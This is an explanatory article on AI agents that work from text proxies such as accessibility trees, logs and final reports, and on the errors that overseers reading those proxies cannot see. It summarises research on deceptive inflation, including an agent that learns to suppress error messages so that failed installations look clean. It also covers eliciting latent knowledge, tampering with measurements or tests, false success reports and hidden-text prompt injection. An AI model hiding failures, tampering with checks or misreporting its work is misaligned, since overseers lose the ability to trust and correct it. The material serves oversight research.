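# AI agents that act through text proxies, and what their overseers miss

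## What agents and overseers read instead of the environment

In an AI agent, a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions. A computer-use agent, for example, operates ordinary software through its graphical interface by clicking buttons, filling in forms and opening files. Other agents edit video or reorganise file systems. A program called the harness gives the model its tools and observations and carries out its commands.

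Agents often observe their environment only through text. An agent reads a description of a web page or a film, then issues a command that changes the page or film itself. The overseer, the person or model that reviews the agent's work during or after the run, may also read only text. This becomes a problem when that text omits a detail that an action depended on.

It helps to distinguish four things. The environment state is everything that is true of the page, file, film or system the agent acts on, whether or not anyone observes it. The rendered view is what a person would see or hear, such as the drawn page, the played video or the finished document. The third and fourth are the text the agent reads and the text the overseer reads, which may be quite different. Both are text proxies, descriptions that stand in for the environment when an agent acts or an overseer reviews.

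Even the rendered view shows only part of the state. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, give the example of a screenshot that shows the application in the foreground, while the state includes every process running on the machine. They describe an agent that receives an observation, which is a partial view of the computer's current state, and chooses its next action based on that observation and the user's instruction. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a test suite for web agents, uses an observation function to map states to observations. Depending on the builder's choice, this function can present the same state as HTML code, a tree of interface elements or a screenshot. An overseer also has an observation function, which need not match the agent's.

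### From a web page to numbered lines

Web agents commonly read a page's accessibility tree, a reduced tree of interface elements that browsers build for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The browser first turns the page's HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of all elements on the page, visible or not. It then derives the accessibility tree from the DOM. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties of an object in this tree: name, description, role and state.

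The role is the kind of thing an element is, such as a button, a link or a heading. The state covers conditions that change with use, such as whether a checkbox has a tick. Standard HTML elements bring their roles with them, but developers also build controls out of generic elements plus styling and script. Such a control can look and behave like a button to anyone with a mouse, and yet, as W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (2023) warns, assistive software may not recognise it as one unless the developer declares the role. (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes the web's technical standards.)

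The accessible name is the short text by which the tree identifies an element, such as "Delete". Browsers compute it by a fixed procedure, which W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, sets out. Slightly simplified, for an element such as a button the browser tries these places in order and stops at the first one that yields any text:

1. other elements on the page that the author has designated as labels (the `aria-labelledby` attribute)
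2. a label that the author has written into the code for assistive software (`aria-label`)
3. a label of the kind HTML itself provides, such as the `alt` text of an image
4. the text inside the element
5. the tooltip

If all five are empty, the name is empty too. A picture of a bin adds nothing to the name unless someone has also written a word for it. The order also matters. If a button displays "Send" but has an `aria-label` of "Cancel", its accessible name is "Cancel", so the tree can be wrong as well as incomplete.

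The browser then withholds some content from assistive software. Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, documentation for the engine that draws pages in Chrome, lists whitespace, plain containers, elements hidden by style rules, and anything the page's author has marked `aria-hidden`. Because `aria-hidden` does not affect how the page is drawn, an element in full view can be absent from the tree. Conversely, under the rules in the W3C draft, an element stays in the tree even if it is fully transparent, off screen, or behind another object. An agent may therefore read text that no human visitor can see. This gives an opening to prompt injection, in which a third party places text in an agent's input to make it follow that party's instructions.

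Bay, in *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools*, works through a small page with the title "How old are you?", a number field labelled "Age" that holds the value 42, and two buttons, "Back" and "Next", inside a container that exists only for layout. The browser's internal tree still has nodes for such containers. Pruning takes them out and attaches their children one level higher. A harness then flattens what remains into lines and numbers them. With duplicates removed, the agent might receive this:

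```
1 page 'How old are you?'
2 spinbutton 'Age' value 42
3 button 'Back'
4 button 'Next'
```

The agent sends `click 4` to press "Next", and the harness looks up the element numbered 4. This turns aiming at a target into choosing from a list, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *WebArena*, which introduced an early set of realistic websites for testing agents.

Tree text is much shorter than HTML. In *Building Browser Agents*, an account of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) shows a text field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines of tree text. Many builders shorten the text further. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints two versions of the same shop-administration page, one with roles and attributes and a shorter one largely without them. The longer version includes a link, number 10, whose name is empty. The shorter version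 omits that link, and its numbering jumps from 9 to 12. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) also add new text. A small language model writes a purpose and a state summary for each region of the page, and the agent at first sees only the purpose of any region that the system classifies as irrelevant to the task. The proxy then contains a model's interpretation of the page as well as a selection from it.

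Builders can also restore information that the text proxy leaves out. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that adds each element's coordinates to the tree, with a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the element is visible. The framework also reports errors. For example, if a click fails because a drop-down menu covers the search button, the agent's next observation includes an error message with the reason.

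Outside the browser, the equivalents are Android's "view hierarchy" and Windows's "UI automation tree". Sager and colleagues describe the Windows tree as often incomplete, because desktop programs are built with many different toolkits. Some agents skip the screen and use a special routine to read the contents of a file, such as a slide deck.

### Transcripts, logs and reports

Footage is reduced to text in a similar way. Speech-recognition software transcribes the soundtrack and gives each word or phrase a start and end time. An editing agent picks the lines to keep, and the harness converts their times into cuts in the video file. Anything that is not speech, such as the speaker's expression, a camera drifting out of focus, or music under the voice, has no line in the transcript. A pause appears only as a gap between two times. Builders can add lines describing shots and sounds, usually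 with the help of another model, but those lines also leave things out.

An agent's run becomes text in several stages. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one run. It grows fast because each step can add a fresh copy of the page, and harnesses trim even the agent's own view of it. Ishmam and Marino, for example, give the model the latest observation and its own earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. A log is shorter still, typically one line per action with the command and any error. A summary, often written by a model, condenses the log. The trace is the part of the trajectory that a person sees, often in summarised form.

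The last of these texts is the final report, the agent's closing message saying what it did. The model writes this message itself. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, the agent sends a command to click element 169, an "Upvote" button, and then a separate command that sends the user a message about the click. The message is one more action, and the harness delivers it whether or not it is accurate.

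Researchers call an overseer a judge when it is a model that labels runs as successful, failed or harmful. They usually score it by precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds.

### Two buttons without names

Suppose a webmail page shows an invoice from a supplier. Above the message are two small icons, a box for "archive" and a bin for "delete". The relevant code is short, and a style sheet draws the icons as background images:

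```
<button class="icon-box"></button>
<button class="icon-bin"></button>
```

The user asks an agent to archive the message. Before the agent sees anything, the browser computes the two names. Neither button has a designated label, an `aria-label`, an HTML label, any text inside or a tooltip, so both names come out empty. The class names in the code would settle the matter, but the procedure does not consult them. Writing `value="delete"` into the second button would not help either: W3C's *Button has non-empty accessible name*, a rule for testing pages, gives a button with exactly that attribute as an example of failure. A screen reader would announce each one simply as "button", according to web.dev's *Buttons do not have an accessible name*. The agent receives:

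```
12 heading 'Invoice for March'
13 button ''
14 button ''
15 link 'Reply'
```

Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can block an agent from completing a task. This agent instead guesses and clicks button 14, which is the bin, a worse outcome than getting stuck. The message disappears from the inbox, as it would have after archiving, and the site shows no confirmation, so the next observation fits what the agent expected. The log records "clicked button 14", and the agent writes in its final report, "I archived the message."

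The line in the log is accurate, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether button 14 archives or deletes. If the harness kept the saved tree, it shows only two blank names. Without the tree, the number means even less. *Snapshots*, from the browser automation tool Playwright, documents a format in which an element's reference is valid only until the page changes.

A correct run would have left a different line, "clicked button 13", but only someone who knows the order of the icons could interpret the number. The final report would have been the same, because the agent would have written "I archived the message" in either case. An invisible error is one that leaves the overseer's proxy exactly as it would have been without the error. Whether an error is invisible therefore depends on the proxy. A reviewer who reads only the report can't detect this deletion, but a screenshot with the click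 marked on it would expose it, and so would checking the bin.

The example is deliberately simple, but real software does have unlabelled buttons. Vardanyan mentions well-known form builders and content management systems that use them to open date pickers and menus.

### Why builders choose text anyway

Playwright gives four reasons for using text instead of screenshots. Text costs less because a page takes fewer tokens (the units in which models read and providers charge) as text than as an image. A reference points to exactly one element, whereas an agent with a screenshot has to estimate coordinates. The same page structure leads to the same interaction every time, while a small shift in layout can make a stored coordinate miss. The model also doesn't need vision. These are a toolmaker's arguments for its own design, but those about cost and precision also appear elsewhere. Sager and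 colleagues add that HTML suits language models because their training data contains a great deal of it.

Screenshots have gaps too. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to web developers, Kulikowski and More note that an agent may find a button in an image and still not know what it does or where it leads. A screenshot usually shows only what is visible in the window. Small, crowded targets are hard to hit, and Vardanyan describes date pickers with cells 24 pixels wide as a persistent problem. A common remedy is to draw numbered boxes over the clickable elements, but this stops working when there are so many boxes that they cover one another. Most systems take a screenshot after each action, so a notice that appears only briefly may not be in any image, and a tree captured at the same moments would miss it too.

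A screenshot shows much of what the tree omits, which Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list as overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the contents of images. Playwright recommends adding screenshots for charts, image-heavy pages and "canvas" applications, which draw their whole interface as a picture. Kulikowski and More say that modern agents combine the sources. Sager and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent should rely on vision, since every program has a screen and many lack good labels, but they caution that two views at once may distract a model with irrelevant content. Whether the extra view makes agents more successful is an empirical question.

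### Who sees more

Builders settle the agent's view and the overseer's view separately, and the gap between them decides which mistakes a review can catch.

Sometimes the agent sees more than the overseer. The agent works from screenshots and full pages, while the overseer gets a list of commands or a summary. In the mail example, such an agent could tell the box from the bin. If it clicked the bin by mistake, it could find the invoice in the deleted messages. The overseer would learn of the mistake only if the agent, or whatever wrote the summary, mentioned it. This kind of oversight depends heavily on the agent's reports being honest and complete.

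The agent and overseer can also read the same proxy, as when a judge receives the saved accessibility trees. Such a judge is easy to build because the trees are already in the trajectory. It can catch faulty reasoning, such as when an agent told to archive reads "Delete" and presses the button anyway, but it cannot detect that button 14 was the bin, because the button's name is also blank in its copy of the tree. If the judge agrees with the agent that the task succeeded, this is weak evidence of success because both relied on the same text.

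In other set-ups the overseer sees more. When a model drives Playwright through its tool server, Playwright opens a visible browser window by default, so the user can watch the rendered page while the agent reads tree text. It can also record video. The command-line version runs without a window unless the user asks for one. An overseer can also bypass the rendered page. Zhou and colleagues describe programs in WebArena that check whether the agent did the job by inspecting the site's underlying database. In the mail example, someone watching the window could see the click land on the bin if they were looking at that moment and remembered the task.

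An agent and its overseer may each see things the other does not. An agent that reads the DOM has the address behind a link, which a person watching the screen may not see, while the person sees the icon, which the agent lacks. Each can therefore catch errors the other would miss. An overseer also may not look at everything available. If a harness keeps two hours of video but the reviewer reads only a five-line summary, the summary is the proxy for that review.

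## The theory of what an overseer can infer from a proxy

When a reviewer reads only a text proxy, the environment can affect the verdict only through that text. In the mail example, the final report is the same whether the agent archived the invoice or deleted it. Whatever the reviewer does with the report, the chance of approval is the same in both cases. It makes no difference whether the reviewer is careless or brilliant, a person or a model. In symbols, write O(s) for the text that state s produces. If O(s) = O(s′), and the verdict depends only on the text, then

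```
P(approve | s) = P(approve | s′)
```

The reviewer can still reject the deletion, but will then reject correct runs with the same text equally often. A reviewer who rejects every report with that text will catch all the errors that don't show in it, but will also block all the correct work reported the same way.

Suppose an agent makes 20 errors over a batch of tasks, and 8 of them are invisible in the text under review. A reviewer who approves any run whose text looks right will miss all 8. If the reviewer catches 90% of the other 12, then 1.2 visible errors remain on average, for a total of 9.2. A second reviewer of the same text, whose lapses are independent of the first's, catches 90% of the remaining visible errors and reduces the total to 8.12. A third would reduce it to 8.012, and no number of further reviewers could bring it below 8. In practice, reviewers may not be independent,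 and two copies of one model will probably miss many of the same errors. Researchers can test this argument by planting faults that leave the text unchanged and comparing the verdicts on runs with and without them.

A summary made only from a log can't be more informative about the environment than the log itself. This follows from a definition that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, which Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) use in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Under this definition, one signal is at most as informative as another if someone who doesn't know the state of the environment could generate the first from the second, perhaps with added randomness. The summary may still be more useful than the log. Emmons and colleagues also study an overseer who makes more mistakes when given complete information, and show that an assistant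 with exactly the overseer's goals may then do best to withhold some of it. In theory, then, a richer view makes more verdicts possible but doesn't always improve them.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an overseer who knows how the environment works and what policy the agent follows (the rule by which it chooses actions) can form calibrated beliefs about the state, even if the agent interferes with the overseer's observations. If the beliefs are calibrated, 30% of the runs to which the overseer assigns a 30% chance of deletion really are deletions. The overseer can then decide whether a batch of runs is trustworthy, but can't tell which runs are bad unless the policy rules out one of the two states.

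### Training on what the overseer sees

The numbers above apply to an agent whose errors are fixed, but training can change those errors because it reinforces whatever the overseer approves. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a system infers from their choices how much they value each run, and the agent is trained to score well on the inferred values. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happens in a run. If they do, and they make unlimited comparisons, their choices determine the true value of every run up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy.

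In the version with partial observation, s stands for the whole sequence of states in a run, and G(s) for its true return, the sum of the rewards along the way. The overseer sees only O(s). From this the overseer forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have happened. The belief can be any probability distribution, including a badly mistaken one. The overseer then values the run at its average return under that belief:

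```
G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of  B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)
```

Standard RLHF assumes the overseer chooses with full information, so it treats the observed return, G_obs, as the true return. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average observed return. The designers want a policy that maximises J, but training pushes towards one that maximises J_obs.

The gap between the two can go either way. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, E⁺ and E⁻, to define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

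- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better partly because the overseer overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. The overseer underestimates it less, but the policy does worse.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, since keeping people informed is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next week's. The word "deceptive" in the other term applies to any policy that training has pushed towards creating false beliefs, whatever happens inside the model, so it does not imply intent.

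Theorem 4.5 of the paper connects these failures to training. Take a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs, and another that is best by J_obs but not by J. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. The reason fits in a few lines. For any policy,

```
J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻
```

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. In the first case the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and in the second that of overjustification.

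The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation for the overseer, and that the agent's actions don't directly affect that observation. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, that comparison data is unlimited, and that training finds the optimum. It models the overseer's choices with a standard formula, under which the better an option looks relative to the other, the more likely the overseer is to choose it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose according to the formula, but they consider it an optimistic assumption, so practical problems should be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how large the failure will be. If the overseer's view omits only trivial things, the selected policy could be almost as good as the best one.

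### An installation log without its errors

The main example in Lang and colleagues is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and receives a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards any error messages. If the installation then fails, the reward drops by 5 + r, where r is how much the overseer minds the concealment.

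The overseer reads only the log. A successful CUDA installation leaves a message, and an ordinary failure leaves an error. After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message about the drivers, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Call the overseer's suspicion h: the probability, on seeing such a log, that it conceals a failure. The log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), the 1 for the drivers minus the suspected loss. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever

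```
h < 5 / (5 + r)
```

When r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so an overseer who is 80% sure that the agent left a failure out of its log still rewards the agent for concealing it. A higher r means the overseer minds concealment more, so less suspicion is enough to deter it. At r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

The table gives the average returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time, r = 1 and the overseer's suspicion is 50%.

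| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Observed return (J_obs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to install CUDA with normal logging, but RLHF selects a policy that hides errors. This policy's observed return exceeds its true return by 1.5, and the gap is entirely overestimation, so this is deceptive inflation. Once the agent has learned this policy, every silent log conceals a failure, and an overseer who knew that would no longer be fooled. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would estimate its average return correctly, so J_obs would equal J, but they call this case unrealistic. In their model, the overseer's belief does not change when the agent's policy does.

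Raising the overseer's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. If the overseer's suspicion is 90%, it will think an agent that honestly stopped there probably hid a failed installation, and the observed return of stopping is −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging has a true and observed return of −2.5, so RLHF selects that instead. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up true return to look better to the overseer.

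In a second example, the overseer may take silence as a sign of success. The agent installs the Python programming language and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows no message whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips it. Suppose the installation works half the time and long logs carry a penalty of 1 because the overseer dislikes them. If the overseer thinks silence is more than 30% likely to mean success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. If the overseer thinks this less than 30% likely, the agent learns to install NumPy with a long log that the overseer does not want to read.

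Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small simulated agents while varying the overseer's belief and the penalty. The results matched the predictions exactly for CUDA, and in all but four cases for NumPy. This confirms the calculations, but it doesn't show whether real reviewers follow the formula as the simulated overseer does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects cases closer to practice. In one from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Although the people judging it watched a rendered video, they sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

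### Correcting for the overseer's beliefs

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF attributes the overseer's approval to what actually happened. If designers knew what the overseer believed had happened on seeing each log, they could attribute the approval to that instead. In the robot case, praise for a hand in front of the ball would then count as praise for grasping it.

Lang and colleagues work out how much this correction can recover. The feedback determines the average return that the overseer expects for each observation, but not how that average divides among the states behind it. Two return functions therefore fit the same feedback if, up to a constant, their difference averages to zero under the overseer's belief for every observation. The difference must also be one that some assignment of rewards to individual states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such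 differences the ambiguity, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** averages returns over the overseer's beliefs and **Γ** adds up the rewards of states into returns.

The CUDA example is still somewhat ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose the overseer considers the two cases equally likely, and each is actually worth 10. Values of 30 with errors switched off and −10 with normal logging have the same average, so they would produce the same feedback. An agent trained on those values would again hide its errors, even though the designers had modelled the overseer perfectly. In the NumPy example, the other logs constrain the values enough to remove the ambiguity.

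Lang and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They simulated an overseer, trained a reward model on the overseer's choices between pairs of runs, and computed the best policy under that model, using two settings of each example. Standard RLHF found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, and the version that took account of the overseer's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the CUDA setting shown in the table, that version's policy still hid errors. In the other CUDA setting it succeeded although the theory predicted remaining ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The theory therefore explains two of the three successes, both in the NumPy example. In all four settings, the designers knew the overseer's beliefs exactly.

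In practice, nobody would know the overseer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. A bigger difficulty is that people don't hold probabilities over every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as "the software works" or "the agent hid an error". A run's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the overseer likes it, and an observation leads the overseer to believe that each feature is present to some degree.

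In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the overseer perceives across all observations span the combinations that can occur. Roughly, the overseer must sometimes perceive the features in different proportions. If "works" and "hid an error" always appear to the overseer in the same ratio, designers can't tell from the feedback how much the overseer values each one. They can if they add runs in which the overseer clearly perceives one without the other. Designers could therefore learn what people think of hidden errors from cases where the errors were in plain view. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments adapt large pretrained models to supply the features and beliefs.

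Even a perfect correction would leave the elementary argument intact. The correction changes what the agent learns to value, but a reviewer who later reads a log with no relevant entry still can't tell which of the two histories produced it.

### Getting the facts from the model

If the agent saw something the overseer did not, that information may be somewhere inside the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such information, a problem now widely known as ELK. In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper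 with the camera so that the picture stays the same.

Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but they don't want to depend on them. A system that can make sufficiently complicated plans might defeat any given set, and they think it is dangerous to race to install sensors faster than one's own AI can defeat them. They point out that the predictor can forecast the picture from a tampered camera only if its calculations take the tampering into account. So they would add a second output, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

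People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give identical answers wherever people understand what happened, so the training data can't favour the honest one. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training data that contains human mistakes favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

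This is a second version of the indistinguishability problem, in which the overseer cannot tell apart two reporters rather than two states. The argument is that ordinary training could produce a human simulator, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case and reject any for which they can construct a plausible failure. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that this approach may overlook methods that exploit helpful structure in real models.

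In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center was optimistic that within a year it would make significant progress towards either solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or clearly understanding why it is difficult. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. The centre's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the aim as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in its vault from cases where it predicts tampering. The centre now works on a more basic problem, finding explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who was returning as executive director, gave the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI overtakes the work.

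### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a narrower form of the problem that is easier to test, in which developers can't observe the outcome directly and rely on several measurements of it. Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system manipulates those measurements so that they indicate success even though the desired outcome hasn't occurred. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests so that they pass.

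Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether a detector could tell real positives from fake ones. All measurements are positive in both cases, but the outcome occurred only in the real ones. Each dataset has a trusted part, simple enough that the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part where they may not. The detector never receives the true labels during training. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

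The first dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. A list contains a diamond object, and lines of code representing a robber and a protector then act on it. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because a hard rock remains in the list and other code has changed the shine measurement and the printed text.

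Someone who sees only three positive results can't separate these cases, but the detector can in principle, because it also processes the program. One of the more successful methods starts with cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a partly successful attempt at tampering. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to recognise what those cases have in common, then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements are positive.

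Results varied widely by dataset. On the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines. On stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may fool the auditors instead, the disagreement method did best but was still far from perfect, while some baselines ranked fake positives above real ones. The disagreement method also beat the baselines on a deliberately artificial text-editing task. On the fourth dataset, which asks whether a function is correct given that its tests pass, no method closed much of the gap to a detector trained on the true labels. This dataset is the closest to ordinary software work, though Roger and colleagues warn that the measurements were also hardest to predict there. They wrote the discrepancies into the data themselves, so the experiments do not show how an AI trained to tamper would behave.

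*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes another, later approach to the ELK problem. It studies probes that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, and reports that they generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. These probes concern facts the model learned in training, which are rather different from an agent's knowledge of what it has just done to a file.

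In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator that produced the feedback, including its weaknesses. When they deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope that the model adapts. In one experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles. With the labels, 64.8% of its answers to paired political questions were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without them and 82.0% before any of this training. In another, the feedback rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong sums. The rate of false agreement was 21.6% on average with labels and 47.9% without, but three of the nine labelled runs showed no real benefit. Both tasks involved single answers. The problem is harder when an agent changes a file the evaluator can't see, and describing a better evaluator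 then helps only if the model can work out what that evaluator would have seen.

### When the agent doesn't know either

All of these methods need the model to have access to the missing fact. Lang and colleagues likewise assume that the policy sees the full state. That assumption is a fair approximation for an agent that works with complete pages while its overseer reads a list of commands, but it fits badly when both read the same accessibility tree. Emmons and colleagues would say that the assistant then has no private information, because the overseer's observations determine the assistant's.

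An agent that guesses between two unlabelled mail buttons has no hidden knowledge of the deletion to elicit. An honest report could still disclose the guess, which would be valuable to a reviewer. But the agent might not notice that it was guessing, and if it confidently misread the situation, an honest report would repeat the mistake. Roger and colleagues give a programming example that also requires no bad motive. A function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but it passes both tests because they are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

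An agent that sees only what the overseer sees can still have bad incentives. The reasoning behind Theorem 4.5 compares average returns and doesn't depend on what the policy can see, so it also applies to agents that read only a proxy, as long as "best" means the best that such an agent can do. For example, the CUDA agent decides whether to discard error messages before anyone could know whether the installation will fail, so it can learn to conceal failures that it never observes.

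The theorem leaves out errors that remain under the best available policy. An agent with a poor view may do as well as its view allows and still occasionally delete the wrong message, and the overseer will overestimate those runs. Changing the feedback would not prevent these errors, since the agent has no better option to learn, but giving the agent a better view might. A high rate of undetected errors is therefore not by itself evidence of deception. An action that withholds information is not by itself evidence of deception either, because Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes reduce what the person observes in order to communicate something more important.

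Final reports break a different assumption in Lang and colleagues' model, that observations depend on the environment alone, because an agent writes its own final report. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing, but they leave this problem out of their analysis. An overseer who relies on reports is therefore in a weaker position than their theorem describes. The CUDA agent could only keep an error out of the log, but an agent that writes a report can also claim a success that never happened.

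### Checking the environment

The elementary argument applies only while the verdict depends on the proxy alone. An overseer who can query the environment gets a second observation, Q(s), and the pair (O(s), Q(s)) may differ between states that have the same O(s). A reviewer who reads "I archived the message" can open the archive, and one who reads a silent installation log can try to run CUDA. In the numerical example, if such checks expose 4 of the 8 invisible errors and the reviewer catches 90% of those 4, the number of undetected errors falls from 9.2 to 5.6, compared with 8.12 when a second reader checks the same text.

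The query has to be about something that differs between the two states. Checking that the invoice has left the inbox can't distinguish archiving from deleting, because both remove it. The overseer also has to make the query while the evidence still exists, since an emptied bin no longer shows what was in it. Finally, the agent must not control the answer, as it does in measurement tampering.

Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question the agent about aspects of the environment that matter to them, and recognise that this leads back to ELK. Unlike a direct check of the environment, the agent's answers can add information only if it saw more than the overseer, and the overseer needs some reason to believe them.

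Checks take time, so overseers will usually check only some runs. Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few hard-to-obtain judgements based on full observation with many easy ones based on partial observation. Choosing which runs to check is hard because some errors leave no sign in the text. Among runs with identical text, the reviewer can do no better than pick at random. But runs with different text may carry different risks. For example, when an agent clicks an unnamed button or runs a command that discards its error messages, the reviewer knows that the text could not have revealed an error at that step, though not whether one occurred.

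## How real interfaces differ from their text descriptions

Without running an agent, researchers can measure how much a text proxy leaves out by counting the differences between a screen and the text that stands in for it. This count doesn't measure how much harm the differences do, because an unnamed button, for example, matters only if a task needs it and nothing else in the text identifies it.

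### Android controls without descriptions

On Android, developers can attach a content description to an element that shows no text, such as "Search" for a magnifying glass. Screen readers announce the description, and agents that work from the phone's accessibility tree read it. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) audits 17,373,614 elements from two datasets that researchers use to build and test phone agents. Rico, from 2017, has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, records people carrying out written instructions, and the audit covered half of its files, with 49,822 screens from about 700 apps.

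The audit discards elements that are invisible or have no area. Any other element needs a description if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it is not a container or an embedded web page
- it displays no text of its own
- it is an image, or something the user can operate

A button that displays the word "Save" needs no description, but one that displays only a bin icon does. Coverage is the share of elements needing a description that actually have one. It is 89,146 of 502,585 in Rico and 837,536 of 1,462,544 in AndroidControl.

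| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, have the lowest coverage in both datasets. Agents use these controls to change settings and enter data. Some text fields have a hint, such as "Email address" in grey, which a screen reader can use as a name. Rico doesn't record hints, but AndroidControl does, and counting them raises its coverage for input controls to only 30.99%.

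The figures probably overstate the problem. The tree does not distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, so the audit counts an undescribed background flourish as a gap. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had two people code 300 elements by hand, the two disagreed most on this distinction. An element without a description may also get a name from an associated label or from text nested inside it. On a settings screen, the words "Dark mode" may be a separate element next to a switch. An agent could work out from the order of the lines that they belong together, but the audit would still count the switch as undescribed.

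Other errors overstate coverage. A fluent but wrong description counts as coverage, as does a placeholder such as "image" or "button", though placeholders make up only 1.95% of the descriptions in AndroidControl, compared with 10.25% in Rico. The calculation also excludes embedded web pages, even though the tree may contain nothing of what they display.

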